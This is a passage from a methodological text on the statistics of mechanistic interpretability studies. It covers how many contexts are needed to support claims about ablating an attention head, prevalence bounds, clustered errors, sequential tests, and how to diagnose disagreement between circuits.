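Often "most" is too weak, and the researcher wants to say that H works in at least some large share of contexts. The simplest case is a sample in which every context agrees. If the true prevalence is π, the probability that n independent contexts all agree is πⁿ. The 95% lower bound is the value of π at which this probability has fallen to 0.05:

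πⁿ = 0.05, so π = 0.05^(1/n)

With any lower prevalence, a unanimous sample would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Contexts, all agreeing | 95% lower bound on prevalence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

One exception in 20 contexts reduces the lower bound on prevalence from 0.86 to 0.78. To support a prevalence of at least 95%, a researcher needs 59 contexts with no exceptions, 93 with one or 124 with two. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also used 59 to bound the rate of rare circuit failures.

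A study that uses only these minimum numbers will often fail. If H works in 99% of contexts, a sample of 59 still contains at least one exception 45% of the time. A plan for 124 contexts that allows two exceptions succeeds 87% of the time. The researcher has to choose the plan in advance, because moving from 59 to 93 contexts after the first exception appears would raise the error rate.

Neuroscientists faced the same limit when they asked how many people show an effect. In a common type of brain-imaging study, a program learns to tell from a person's brain activity which kind of picture the person saw. Researchers then test whether its average accuracy across people is above chance. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, showed that passing this test doesn't show that the effect is typical. A person's true accuracy can't be below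 chance, because the amount of information in brain activity can't be negative, so the true average is above chance even if only a small minority of people have the effect. In the paper's simulations, the test even became easier to pass as people's responses became less consistent.

Some interpretability scores have the same property. KL divergence and absolute effect size are never negative, so their population average is above zero even if H matters in only one context out of a thousand. A change in log-odds can be positive or negative, which is a good reason to base claims about direction on it.

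Allefeld and colleagues recommend estimating prevalence instead, and propose calling an effect "typical" if most of the population has it. Their lower bound on prevalence rises with the strength of the evidence within each person, but it can't exceed 0.05^(1/N) for N people. They applied the method to 12 people who looked at pictures of different kinds of object. The maximum for 12 people is 0.78, but the limited number of random shuffles in their test lowered it to 0.70. About half of the brain locations with a detectable effect reached 0.70. An ablation without randomness has no measurement error, so if all N sampled contexts show the effect, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/N).

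Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, give a more flexible method. They run a statistical test on each person separately and count the positive results. If the test has a false positive rate of α and a share γ of people would give a true positive, the expected share of positive results is

θ = (1 − γ)α + γ

In one of their simulations, 50 people had effects in both directions that averaged zero across the population. The test was positive for 32 of them. The best estimate of γ was 0.62, with a 96% probability that it lay between 0.47 and 0.76. A test of the average correctly found no average effect, though most people had a detectable one.

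For a plain ablation, α is zero and the count needs no correction. With a uniform prior on prevalence, 20 agreements out of 20 give a Bayesian lower bound of 0.87, almost the same as the 0.86 above. The correction matters when the intervention has a random component. A researcher who patches from randomly chosen source prompts could use many sources in each context, test each context separately and count the contexts that pass. For a claim about direction, only effects in the claimed direction should count.

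Ince and colleagues found that adding people helps less above about 50. Confidence intervals also narrow more slowly as the sample grows. If the claim holds in half of the contexts tested, the 95% interval extends about 20 percentage points either side with 20 contexts, 13 with 50 and 7 with 200. Fifty contexts is therefore a reasonable number for a rough estimate of prevalence, but far too few to support a claim of 99% prevalence.

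In *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) say that the method also applies to deep neural networks and to sampled units such as neurons. They point out that samples of quite different sizes can give the same lower bound. Four positive results out of 5, 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20 and 22 out of 50 all put the prevalence above about 0.25. The larger samples estimate the prevalence much more precisely, so a paper should report the whole interval, not just the lower bound.

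### The average

An average claim needs a number that depends on how much the effects vary. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 × s / √n either side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation of the effects. Dividing by the mean gives the margin as a share of the effect:

relative margin = 1.96 × CV / √n

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. With a CV of 0.5, which is close to what Méloux and colleagues measured for many single connections, 25 contexts give a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.5 / 5, or about 20%. With a CV of 1, the same margin takes about 100 contexts. Halving the margin to 10% takes four times as many contexts.

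Showing that the average isn't zero is much cheaper. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for planning comparisons between two language models that answer the same questions. Running one model on the same contexts with and without an intervention is the same design. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² = 7.85 × s² / δ²

where δ is the smallest average effect worth detecting. If δ equals the standard deviation, this gives 8 contexts, or about 10 after a correction for small samples. A researcher with a CV of 1 therefore needs about ten contexts to show that H matters on average, but a hundred to say how much.

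The standard deviation usually comes from a pilot on the development contexts, and a small pilot estimates it imprecisely. With ten contexts and normally distributed effects, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 1.8 times the estimate. The study would then need 3.3 times as many contexts as planned.

A worse problem arises when most of the effect comes from a few contexts. Take the earlier head whose removal raised the log-odds by 0.1 in 90% of contexts and lowered them by 3 in the rest. The CV is about 4.4, so a 20% margin of error requires roughly 1,900 contexts. A sample of 25 has about a 7% chance of including none of the contexts where removal lowers the log-odds. The researcher would then see 25 identical effects of +0.1 and report the wrong sign for the average effect, with no apparent uncertainty. To have a 95% chance of including at least one context from a group, a sample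 needs 29 contexts if the group makes up 10% of the population and 299 if it makes up 1%.

If effects in the invented data for head H vary equally within every band, a sample with equal numbers from each band needs 2.6 times as many contexts to estimate the population average as precisely as one drawn in proportion to the bands' shares. Measuring the average of 0.149 to within 20% would take about 300 contexts drawn in proportion, or about 780 drawn equally from each band. Someone who wants both to compare the bands and to measure the population average precisely may do better with two separate samples.

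### Every band and every context

For a claim about every band, these numbers apply within each band. A claim that H works in most contexts in all five bands needs each band to pass its own sign test. The 5% threshold needs no correction for multiple tests, because a lucky result in one band isn't enough to support the claim.

Requiring every band to pass lowers power, because one band failing by chance is enough to reject the claim. With 20 contexts per band and a prevalence of 0.8 in each, a single band passes 80% of the time, but all five pass only 34% of the time. With 30 contexts per band (150 in total), of which 20 must agree, all five pass 88% of the time. Supporting a prevalence of 0.95 in every band takes at least 59 contexts per band, or 295 in total.

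Relative margins make no sense when a band's average is close to zero, as in the bottom band of the invented data, so an absolute margin works better there. If the standard deviation is 0.26, about 26 contexts are enough to estimate the band's average to within 0.1.

No number of sampled contexts proves a universal claim. The bound 0.05^(1/n) approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. In a population of 10,000 contexts, a sample of 299 with no exceptions is still consistent with about 100 exceptions in the population. Allefeld and colleagues likewise say that statistical inference cannot, even in principle, show that an effect is present in every person.

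### When 200 contexts are worth 36

These numbers are for independent contexts, and prompts from the same template are not independent. Suppose a researcher writes 20 templates and fills each with 10 landmarks, which gives 200 prompts. The effect on each prompt then has one part shared across the template and another specific to the landmark filled in. If σ² is the total variance and ρ is the correlation between two effects from the same template, the shared part has variance ρσ² and the specific part has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

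The average over all the prompts includes only 20 template parts but 200 filling parts, so its variance is

ρσ²/20 + (1 − ρ)σ²/200

With ρ = 0.5, this variance is 0.025σ² + 0.0025σ², or 0.0275σ². The average of n independent contexts has a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when n = 1/0.0275, or about 36.

This agrees with the earlier formula for repeated trials, in which N contexts in groups of m are equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the next table, ρ stays at 0.5 and the design varies.

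| Templates | Fillings per template | Prompts | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Going from 10 to 100 fillings takes ten times as much computation and adds the equivalent of about three contexts. Twenty templates can never provide the equivalent of more than 40 contexts here, however many landmarks the researcher tries. Adding templates is almost always a better use of effort than adding fillings.

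In a real study ρ is unknown, and the data have to supply it. Clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped data, do this automatically. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* adapts them to language-model tests:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄) )

Here SE is the usual standard error, d̄ is the average effect, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different contexts from the same group. If effects from one template tend to lie on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the effects are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

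The threefold increase mentioned earlier comes from DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, where the ratio was 3.05 for an Anthropic model. About nine questions therefore gave as much information as one independent question. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in many languages, the ratio was 1.88, so it took about 3.5 questions to match one independent question. On the reading test RACE-H the ratio was only 1.10, so how much grouping matters depends on the data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements the correction and power calculations. Its description wrongly attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same question rather than to questions that share a passage.

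The correction doesn't help with the prevalence bound. If all 200 prompts agree, their signs don't vary, so the correlation between signs can't be estimated. Treating the prompts as 200 independent contexts would give a bound of 0.985. The safe choice is to use one randomly chosen filling per template, which leaves 20 independent contexts and a bound of 0.86.

### Repeats that don't add contexts

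A study can also repeat a measurement on the same context, for instance by patching from several source prompts. The repeats make the estimate of that context's effect more precise but don't add a new context.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count contexts well in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They studied whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits of the same size, meaning the one that more often behaves correctly on held-out prompts, usually by giving the same answer as the full model. For each task, they computed the scores on 100 prompts and tested behaviour on another 100. They replaced activations outside a circuit with activations from other prompts, called donors, and used three donors per prompt. They averaged over the three donors within each prompt before averaging over prompts, and their bootstrap resamples prompts, so the sample size is 100 and not 300.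 They also used the same donors for every circuit, so no circuit can score higher because it got a lucky donor.

Geng and colleagues compared circuits that four automatic search methods found in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the worse circuit scored better on a common measure of faithfulness. But 100 prompts can't settle the closest comparisons. In one experiment, which compared the published John and Mary circuit with edited versions of it, the worse circuit's agreement with the model was only 0.33 percentage points lower on average when it scored better. With 100 prompts and three donors, that is one answer in 300. Other reversals were much larger, including hundreds with a gap of at least five points, and these provide most of the paper's evidence. Geng and colleagues also note that one circuit can appear in many pairs, so their rates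 describe only the circuits they compared.

Training runs raise the same issue. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) worked with models that process both text and images, and used each model's own image generator to draw what a word's internal state represents. They trained three models so that the drawing for "it" would show the right object, for example a sandwich after "He ate it" and a candle after "He lit it". In one model, BAGEL, the success rate rose from 2% to 86%. With 120 test pairs and three random seeds, each model had 360 results. But for the confidence intervals, they averaged the seeds within each test pair and resampled whole noun pairs, keeping both orders of the nouns together. They state in their supplement that seeds do not count as independent test items. More seeds would show whether the training works reliably, but finding out whether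 it works on new sentences requires testing it on them.

Repeats help when they remove noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of a hypothetical test with 198 questions. The test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 percentage points between two models with one sampled answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Reading the probabilities directly is like having unlimited answers, but by the same formula it lowers the detectable difference only to about 6.6 points, because the remaining variation is between questions. A researcher who measures log-odds has already removed the sampling noise and can spend the computing time on new contexts.

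### Adding contexts until the result is significant

Suppose 20 contexts give a p-value of 0.08, and the researcher runs ten more to see whether it drops below 0.05. This raises the false positive rate above 5%, because that rate assumes a single test. If H has no effect, each further test is another chance for random variation to push the p-value below 0.05. The researcher would not have added contexts if the first result had been significant, so the extra tests can only add false positives.

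For a two-sided test of an average at the 5% level, a standard calculation gives a false positive rate of about 8% if the test is run at two evenly spaced points during data collection, 14% at five points and 19% at ten. If data collection and testing continue indefinitely, the test eventually passes even if the average effect is exactly zero.

A researcher can validly check the result after each new context by using the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To apply it to signs, they choose beforehand a prevalence to test against 0.5, say 0.8, and start with a score of 1. They multiply the score by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, after each context that agrees with the claim, and by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, after each one that doesn't. They can stop and report support for the claim as soon as the score reaches 20.

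If agreement is no more likely than a coin flip, the score doesn't grow on average:

0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1

A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false positive rate therefore stays at or below 5% no matter how often the researcher checks the score.

Seven agreements in a row are enough, since 1.6⁷ is 26.8 and the score only has to reach 20. Each disagreement raises the total required by three contexts, so the test passes at 10 contexts with one disagreement, 13 with two and 16 with three. On average, it takes about 17 contexts if the true prevalence is 0.8 and about 60 if it is 0.7. If the prevalence is below about 0.66, the score tends to shrink even when the claim is true. The researcher should therefore set a maximum in advance, perhaps 100 contexts, and report the result as undecided if the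 score hasn't reached 20 by then.

This flexibility makes the test stricter. A result of 15 out of 20 passes the ordinary sign test but scores only 11.8 here. The contexts must also be independent and come in random order, so a run of ten fillings from one template would invalidate the guarantee. The share of agreements at the stopping point tends to overstate the prevalence, because the researcher stops after a good run. The test therefore supports a claim about direction, but estimating prevalence requires either a sample size fixed in advance or intervals like Asiaee's, which remain valid when the researcher checks the results repeatedly.

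### The case for a small sample

Some sciences do well with tiny samples. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends the practice in psychology. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how memories fade by testing only himself, and his results have held up for more than a century. Papers on vision often report two or three observers, many of them members of the laboratory, yet the field shows no sign of the replication failures found elsewhere in psychology. Smith and Little admit that famous successes are a biased sample of old studies, so they base their argument on how such experiments work.

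Each observer completes many trials, so each person's result is precise. The theories predict the shape of a whole curve, which is much harder to get right by luck than the direction of a difference. Experimenters also reduce the differences between people, for instance by adjusting an image's contrast to each observer's detection threshold. A study with three observers is therefore three replications of a complete experiment.

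An ablation study has some of these strengths. Its measurements are nearly exact, and choosing contexts with similar starting probabilities is a little like adjusting the contrast for each observer. But in a study of one language model, the model corresponds to the observer, and the contexts correspond to trials rather than to observers. The argument therefore supports testing one model on a thousand contexts much more strongly than it supports testing it on three.

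A context can serve as an observer if the researcher runs a whole experiment in it. Lindsey and colleagues came close with the Dallas prompt, where they predicted the effects of several different interventions and then checked them. Ince and colleagues calculate how quickly such evidence accumulates. If a test has a 1 in 20 chance of passing by chance in one observer, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing so in three particular observers. A prediction of only the sign of an effect has a 1 in 2 chance of being right by chance, so three such predictions have a 1 in 8 chance of all being right. Three contexts with several confirmed predictions each are therefore far stronger evidence than three contexts that each show only a fall in log-odds.

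Even so, they are strong evidence only that the mechanism exists and operates in those contexts. From three successes out of three, we can conclude at most that the prevalence is above 0.37, however convincing each one is. Vision scientists can generalise from three observers because people's visual systems differ little on the tasks they study. Contexts are less uniform, as the steering vectors that backfired on a third of questions show. Smith and Little themselves say that studying how a process is distributed in a population requires larger samples.

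### Numbers for planning

The numbers below are for contexts drawn independently from the population the claim covers. If the contexts come in groups of m with a within-group correlation of ρ, claims about an average need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many contexts. For claims about direction or prevalence, the simplest rule is to count each group as one context.

| Claim about removing H | Assumptions | Contexts |
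|---|---|---|
| It lowers the target's log-odds in this context | No randomness in the intervention | 1 |
| It lowers them in most contexts | One-sided 5% sign test, at least 80% power, true prevalence 0.8 | 18 (20 also works) |
| The same | True prevalence 0.7 | 37 |
| The same | True prevalence 0.6 | About 160 |
| It lowers them in at least 86% of contexts | 95% confidence, no exceptions | 20 |
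| It lowers them in at least 95% of contexts | 95% confidence, with no, one or two exceptions | 59, 93 or 124 |
| It lowers them in at least 99% of contexts | 95% confidence, no exceptions | 299 |
| It changes them on average | Two-sided 5% t-test, 80% power, CV of 1 | About 10 |
| It lowers them by a stated average, to within 20% | 95% confidence, CV of 0.5 | About 25 |
| The same | CV of 1 | About 100 |
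| It lowers them in most contexts in each of five bands | True prevalence 0.8 in every band, 88% chance that all five pass | 30 per band, 150 in total |
| It lowers them in every context | None | The whole population |

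## What to do when contexts disagree

When a study covers enough contexts, some will often contradict the others. For example, removing head H might lower the log-odds of "Rome" in most contexts, have no effect in a few and raise them in the rest. The researcher can work through the possible explanations rather than average the results or drop the contexts that don't fit. The proposed order starts with the most mundane explanation, sampling noise, then moves to the choice of measurement, other components that compensate for H, and finally a different mechanism. Recent studies provide tests for most of these steps.

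### Is the difference larger than sampling noise?

A plain ablation has no sampling noise within a single context, so if its effect differs between two contexts, the difference is real. Noise matters when a researcher compares groups of contexts, because a different sample of contexts from each group would have given different averages.

In the invented data for head H, the mean fall in log-odds is 0.70 in the 0.1–0.5 band and 1.00 in the 0.5–0.9 band, a difference of 0.30. Each mean comes from four contexts, and the effects within a band have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the standard error of the difference is 0.26 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.18. The difference would have to exceed about 0.39 to be significant at the 5% level, so it does not need an explanation yet.

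Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did something similar for circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. One variant of the John and Mary task replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", for example, and another adds a third person. For each variant, they searched for a circuit on 600 prompts and kept another 200 for testing. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. They then ran the circuit from variant i on the test prompts of variant j and compared it with variant j's own circuit:

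shortfall (i → j) = faithfulness of circuit j on variant j − faithfulness of circuit i on variant j

To see how large a shortfall chance alone could produce, they resampled a variant's 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, and recorded how much the same circuit's faithfulness differed between the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. The floors ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points of faithfulness, with a median of 5.6. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

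Two independent samples differ by more than 2.77 standard errors only 5% of the time, so a floor of 5.6 points implies a standard error of about 2 points. With 50 test prompts instead of 200, the floor would have been about 11 points, and a shortfall of 10 points would have been indistinguishable from noise.

These results cover the 136 pairs of variants compared. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the object in one of them. In sequence completion, it continues a repeated list.

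| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most of the disagreement is therefore larger than the noise floor, but it may still be unimportant. The floors for addition are so low (1.3 to 3.1 points) that two pairs count as one-way failures even though no shortfall on that task exceeds about 3 points.

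The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the search for the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that name the giver first had a score of 0.85 on a mixture of both name orders, while the circuit found on that mixture scored only 0.73 on it. A circuit's score therefore depends on more than whether it was found on the kind of prompts it is tested on, and many of the 86 one-way failures may only mean that one search found a better circuit than the other. Rai and colleagues suggest instead that one mechanism includes the other or partly overlaps with it. Repeating the search on two halves of the same variant's prompts and comparing the faithfulness of the two circuits would give a fuller noise floor.

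The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are harder to dismiss, and Rai and colleagues treat only these as their strongest evidence that the mechanisms differ. In all three models, neither circuit transferred when names were replaced with letters, with shortfalls between 7.8 and 27.0 points. The other failures are less uniform. One pair in Qwen has a shortfall of 30.1 points in one direction but only 5.9 in the other, where the floor was at least 5.5.

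### Is the measurement to blame?

A difference between contexts that is above the noise floor can still come from the measurement scale or from general damage to the model. As with any effect, the remedies are to compare changes in log-odds and to subtract the effects of matched control heads at similar starting probabilities.

Scores that divide by a gap need particular care, because the gap can differ between the groups. For one entity-binding variant in Qwen, the gap between the full model and the model without any circuit was almost zero, and the noise floor was about 122 points. Rai and colleagues excluded the only pair that used this variant. They also warn that a drop in faithfulness may reflect difficulty rather than a change of mechanism. For instance, GPT-2 small answers about 99% of the standard John and Mary prompts correctly, but only 61% of prompts with three people.

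### Do other components make up the difference?

If the difference survives these checks, H may still be doing the same thing in every context while the rest of the model reacts differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a patching effect always includes such reactions and gives a formula for them.

Suppose a model has only two heads that can supply "Rome". H looks up the landmark and K copies the name from earlier in the text. A researcher runs the model with each head's clean or corrupted output and records the log-odds of "Rome":

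| | K clean | K corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| H clean | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| H corrupted | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Noising H, which means corrupting it while K stays clean, lowers the log-odds by 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1. Denoising H, which means restoring it while K stays corrupted, raises them by 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. The interaction is the first effect minus the second:

INT = 2.0 − 1.8 − 1.9 + 0.5 = −1.2

INT is negative because K compensates for H, so H seems unimportant as long as K works. If the two heads depended on each other, so that the log-odds were 2.0 with both clean and 0.5 otherwise, noising H would lower the log-odds by 1.5, denoising it would leave them unchanged, and INT would be +1.5. In a real model, all the routes that bypass H play the role of K.

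A second context doesn't mention Rome earlier, so K has nothing to copy. Corrupting H there lowers the log-odds from 1.8 to 0.5, an effect of 1.3, compared with 0.1 in the first context. But H contributes the same in both contexts, and with K also corrupted, its effect is 1.3 in each. Checking this takes two extra runs per context, one with K corrupted and one with both heads corrupted. If H's effects still differ with K corrupted, K isn't the reason for the difference.

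Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of John and Mary prompts. Head 9 in layer 9 had the largest denoising effect of the model's 144 heads, a logit difference of 2.58, but its noising effect of 0.29 ranked twelfth. Head 2 in layer 10, a backup head, had an effect of only 0.05 in the intact model, but 0.31 once they had ablated the main heads that copy the right name. Head 2 in layer 11, another backup head, went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. A researcher who compared contexts where the main heads are active with contexts where they are not could easily mistake head 2 in layer 11 for a head with two functions.

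The effect of ablating a whole group of heads can reverse in the same way. Ablating all the heads outside the published John and Mary circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. As a result, ablating every head in the model lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

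Compensation still needs a test in each case. Earlier work had found four backup heads that behave much like the main ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the main heads changed the effect of three of these backup heads by at most 0.02. Searching for compensating heads can also take a long time, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. It makes sense to look for candidates on the development contexts, for example among heads that attend to the same word as H.

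The source prompts can create disagreement too. Interactions are usually small when the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly the same. Noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names (rank correlation 0.92), but the correlation fell to 0.51 with unrelated names. If only some contexts have closely matched source prompts, H can appear to have different effects for that reason alone, so every context should have the same kind of source prompt.

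Apart from the count of 860, most of these figures are averages over prompts. Using the interaction to explain why one context differs from another is a reasonable extension, but the study doesn't test it directly.

### Do the contexts use different mechanisms?

Two recent studies seem to give opposite answers to this question. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each John and Mary prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts with an attention head that attends to a particular token and finds which earlier components caused that attention. It splits the head's input into each component's contribution along each direction the head responds to, then removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become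 connections in the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure for heads further upstream. The trace needs one normal run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

The circuits fell into clusters that depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads received different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Similarly, they found that the model reused components across languages but often sent language-specific signals between them.

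*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reaches the opposite conclusion about a simpler task. The model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They tested five frequency conditions (four bands and a mixed control) on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh datasets per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, as one would expect if the model treated rare words differently.

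To test this, they separated the edges found in all five conditions from those found in only one. They added one band's specific edges to the shared ones and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own band

In Pythia-1.4B, the band-specific edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the other conditions, a ratio of 0.97. The ratio would be close to 0 if these edges did something that only rare words need, but the lowest for any model was 0.81, in the smallest one. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the gain comes from these particular edges, and it is nearly the same for every band.

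In the study, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy, excluding the 70-million-parameter model. The edges found in all five conditions are too few to do the task, and recover from 71.4% of the accuracy in the smallest model down to 13.7% in the largest.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also used interchange tests, which swap internal states between contexts, and reports that states were interchangeable across the bands. In a copying task, for example, one could take the state of an attention head while the model reads rare words and insert it at the same point while the model reads common ones. The model should still copy the right word if the head passes on something general, such as the position to copy from, but copying should fail if the head works differently for rare words.

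A result from Pythia-1.4B fits this picture less well. Circuits from low-frequency words were 92.1% accurate on high-frequency words, but circuits from high-frequency words were only 71.7% accurate on low-frequency words. The low-frequency circuits are larger and the low-frequency words are harder, which may explain the gap. Under the noise-floor rule above, the gap would probably still count as a one-way failure.

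The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Changing the order of the names can change which clues are available for finding the right one, while replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying problem unchanged. The table of transfer results supports this reading. All nine pairs transferred in both directions for sequence completion, which is close to the copying task, but only three of 21 did for the John and Mary task. The two studies also compare different things, since two circuits can contain the same heads and edges but carry different signals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether circuits transfer between prompt families, so the clusters show that the model processes the prompts differently, but not that a circuit from one family would fail on another.

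The transfer test is still needed when the overlap is small or the pooled score is good. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for a subgraph of GPT-2 small that does the John and Mary task with every other edge set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The first subgraph had 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, and both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Because two searches on the same task can find mostly different edges, finding different edges in two contexts is weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms in them.

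Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports several mechanisms for the task at once, in normal operation and not just as backups. Their results give some reason for caution. When they removed the first subgraph and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. This happened even though the second subgraph could do the task in isolation and 1,193 of its 1,289 edges remained. The search shows that a set of edges can do the task, but not that the model relies on it. A subgraph also counts as correct if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, by any margin.

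High faithfulness across all contexts can also mislead. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The pooled circuit had combined edges from these two circuits, and 98% of its edges were in at least one of them. From the pooled score alone, a researcher could have reported one mechanism for two unrelated tasks.

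Transfer tests should keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. As a result, very different circuits can all seem to work in every context.

To test a claim about one head, H, a researcher can swap its output directly, without analysing circuits. Suppose removing H matters after "The Colosseum is in" but not after "Which city is the Colosseum in? Answer:". The researcher can save H's output from the first prompt and insert it at the last token of the second, then repeat this with H's output from a sentence about the Louvre. If the first swap favours "Rome" and the second favours "Paris", the model can still use that output in the question format, and H probably just doesn't produce it there. If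 neither swap has any effect, the later layers may not use H's output in questions. This test is a proposal, and the heads that compensate for H can interfere with it too.

### Narrowing the claim and testing it again

If H really behaves differently in different contexts, the original claim is too broad. The researcher can repair it by narrowing the population or by adding a condition, such as "H supports 'Rome' when the text has not mentioned Rome before". Another person must be able to check the condition without running the intervention. "H supports 'Rome' in contexts where H is active in recalling locations" is not a repair if the only sign of that activity is that removing H lowers the log-odds of "Rome".

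Grouping prompts automatically can suggest conditions. Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by their high-scoring edges, without using variant labels, then searched for a circuit in each cluster. For the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants, and in four cases different circuits clearly worked on different variants. But random division also produced a boundary in two of the seven pairs. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random division. They therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses.

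The narrowed claim needs to be tested on new contexts, because the researcher arrived at it by looking at the old ones. Suppose H is irrelevant, so that removing it is as likely to raise the target's log-odds as to lower them. The researcher tests 20 contexts, and the log-odds fall in 11 and rise in 9. They then label the contexts in ten unrelated ways, such as long or short and question or statement, and each label happens to split them into two groups of ten. The log-odds fall in nine of the ten contexts that end in "in". The researcher narrows the claim to those ten contexts and runs a sign test on the same data, which gives a p-value of 0.011.

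That p-value would be right for one group chosen in advance. Here the researcher had 20 groups to choose from, and the chance that at least one would contain nine or more falls is about 19%. With 50 labels it would be about 66%. The test result therefore mostly reflects how many groups the researcher searched. In ten new contexts that end in "in", an irrelevant head would produce nine or more falls only 1.1% of the time, which matches the p-value.

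In the extreme case, a researcher deletes the exceptions. If the researcher drops the three contexts in which head H failed, the remaining 17 successes out of 17 give a p-value below 0.00001 and an apparent lower bound on prevalence of 0.84.

The researcher can move the old test contexts into the development set and use them freely to look for a condition. New test contexts then have to come from documents or templates that the study hasn't used. The narrowed claim needs as many test contexts as any other claim of its kind, so if the condition is rare, the researcher may have to search a much larger pool to find enough. The report should also state how much of the original population the narrowed claim covers. In the invented data, a claim limited to starting probabilities of at least 0.1 covers only 15%.

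A conditional claim also predicts what happens when the condition doesn't hold, so the researcher needs new contexts that meet the condition and new contexts that don't. They have to test the difference between the two groups directly, because nearly identical results can pass a test in one group and fail it in the other. With 20 contexts in each group, for example, 15 falls pass a one-sided sign test and 14 do not. The researcher can sometimes also edit the texts, for example by adding an earlier mention of Rome, to see whether the effect changes as the claim predicts.

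If the narrowed claim fails on the fresh contexts, the researcher can narrow it again, but the new version needs testing on another fresh set. Each round also adds a chance of a false positive. With three rounds at the 5% level, an irrelevant head has a 14% chance of passing at least once. It is therefore sensible to limit the number of rounds in advance, divide the threshold by that number, and publish the failed versions. If every narrowed version fails, the researcher can still report how often H has the effect and say that the reason for the exceptions is unknown.
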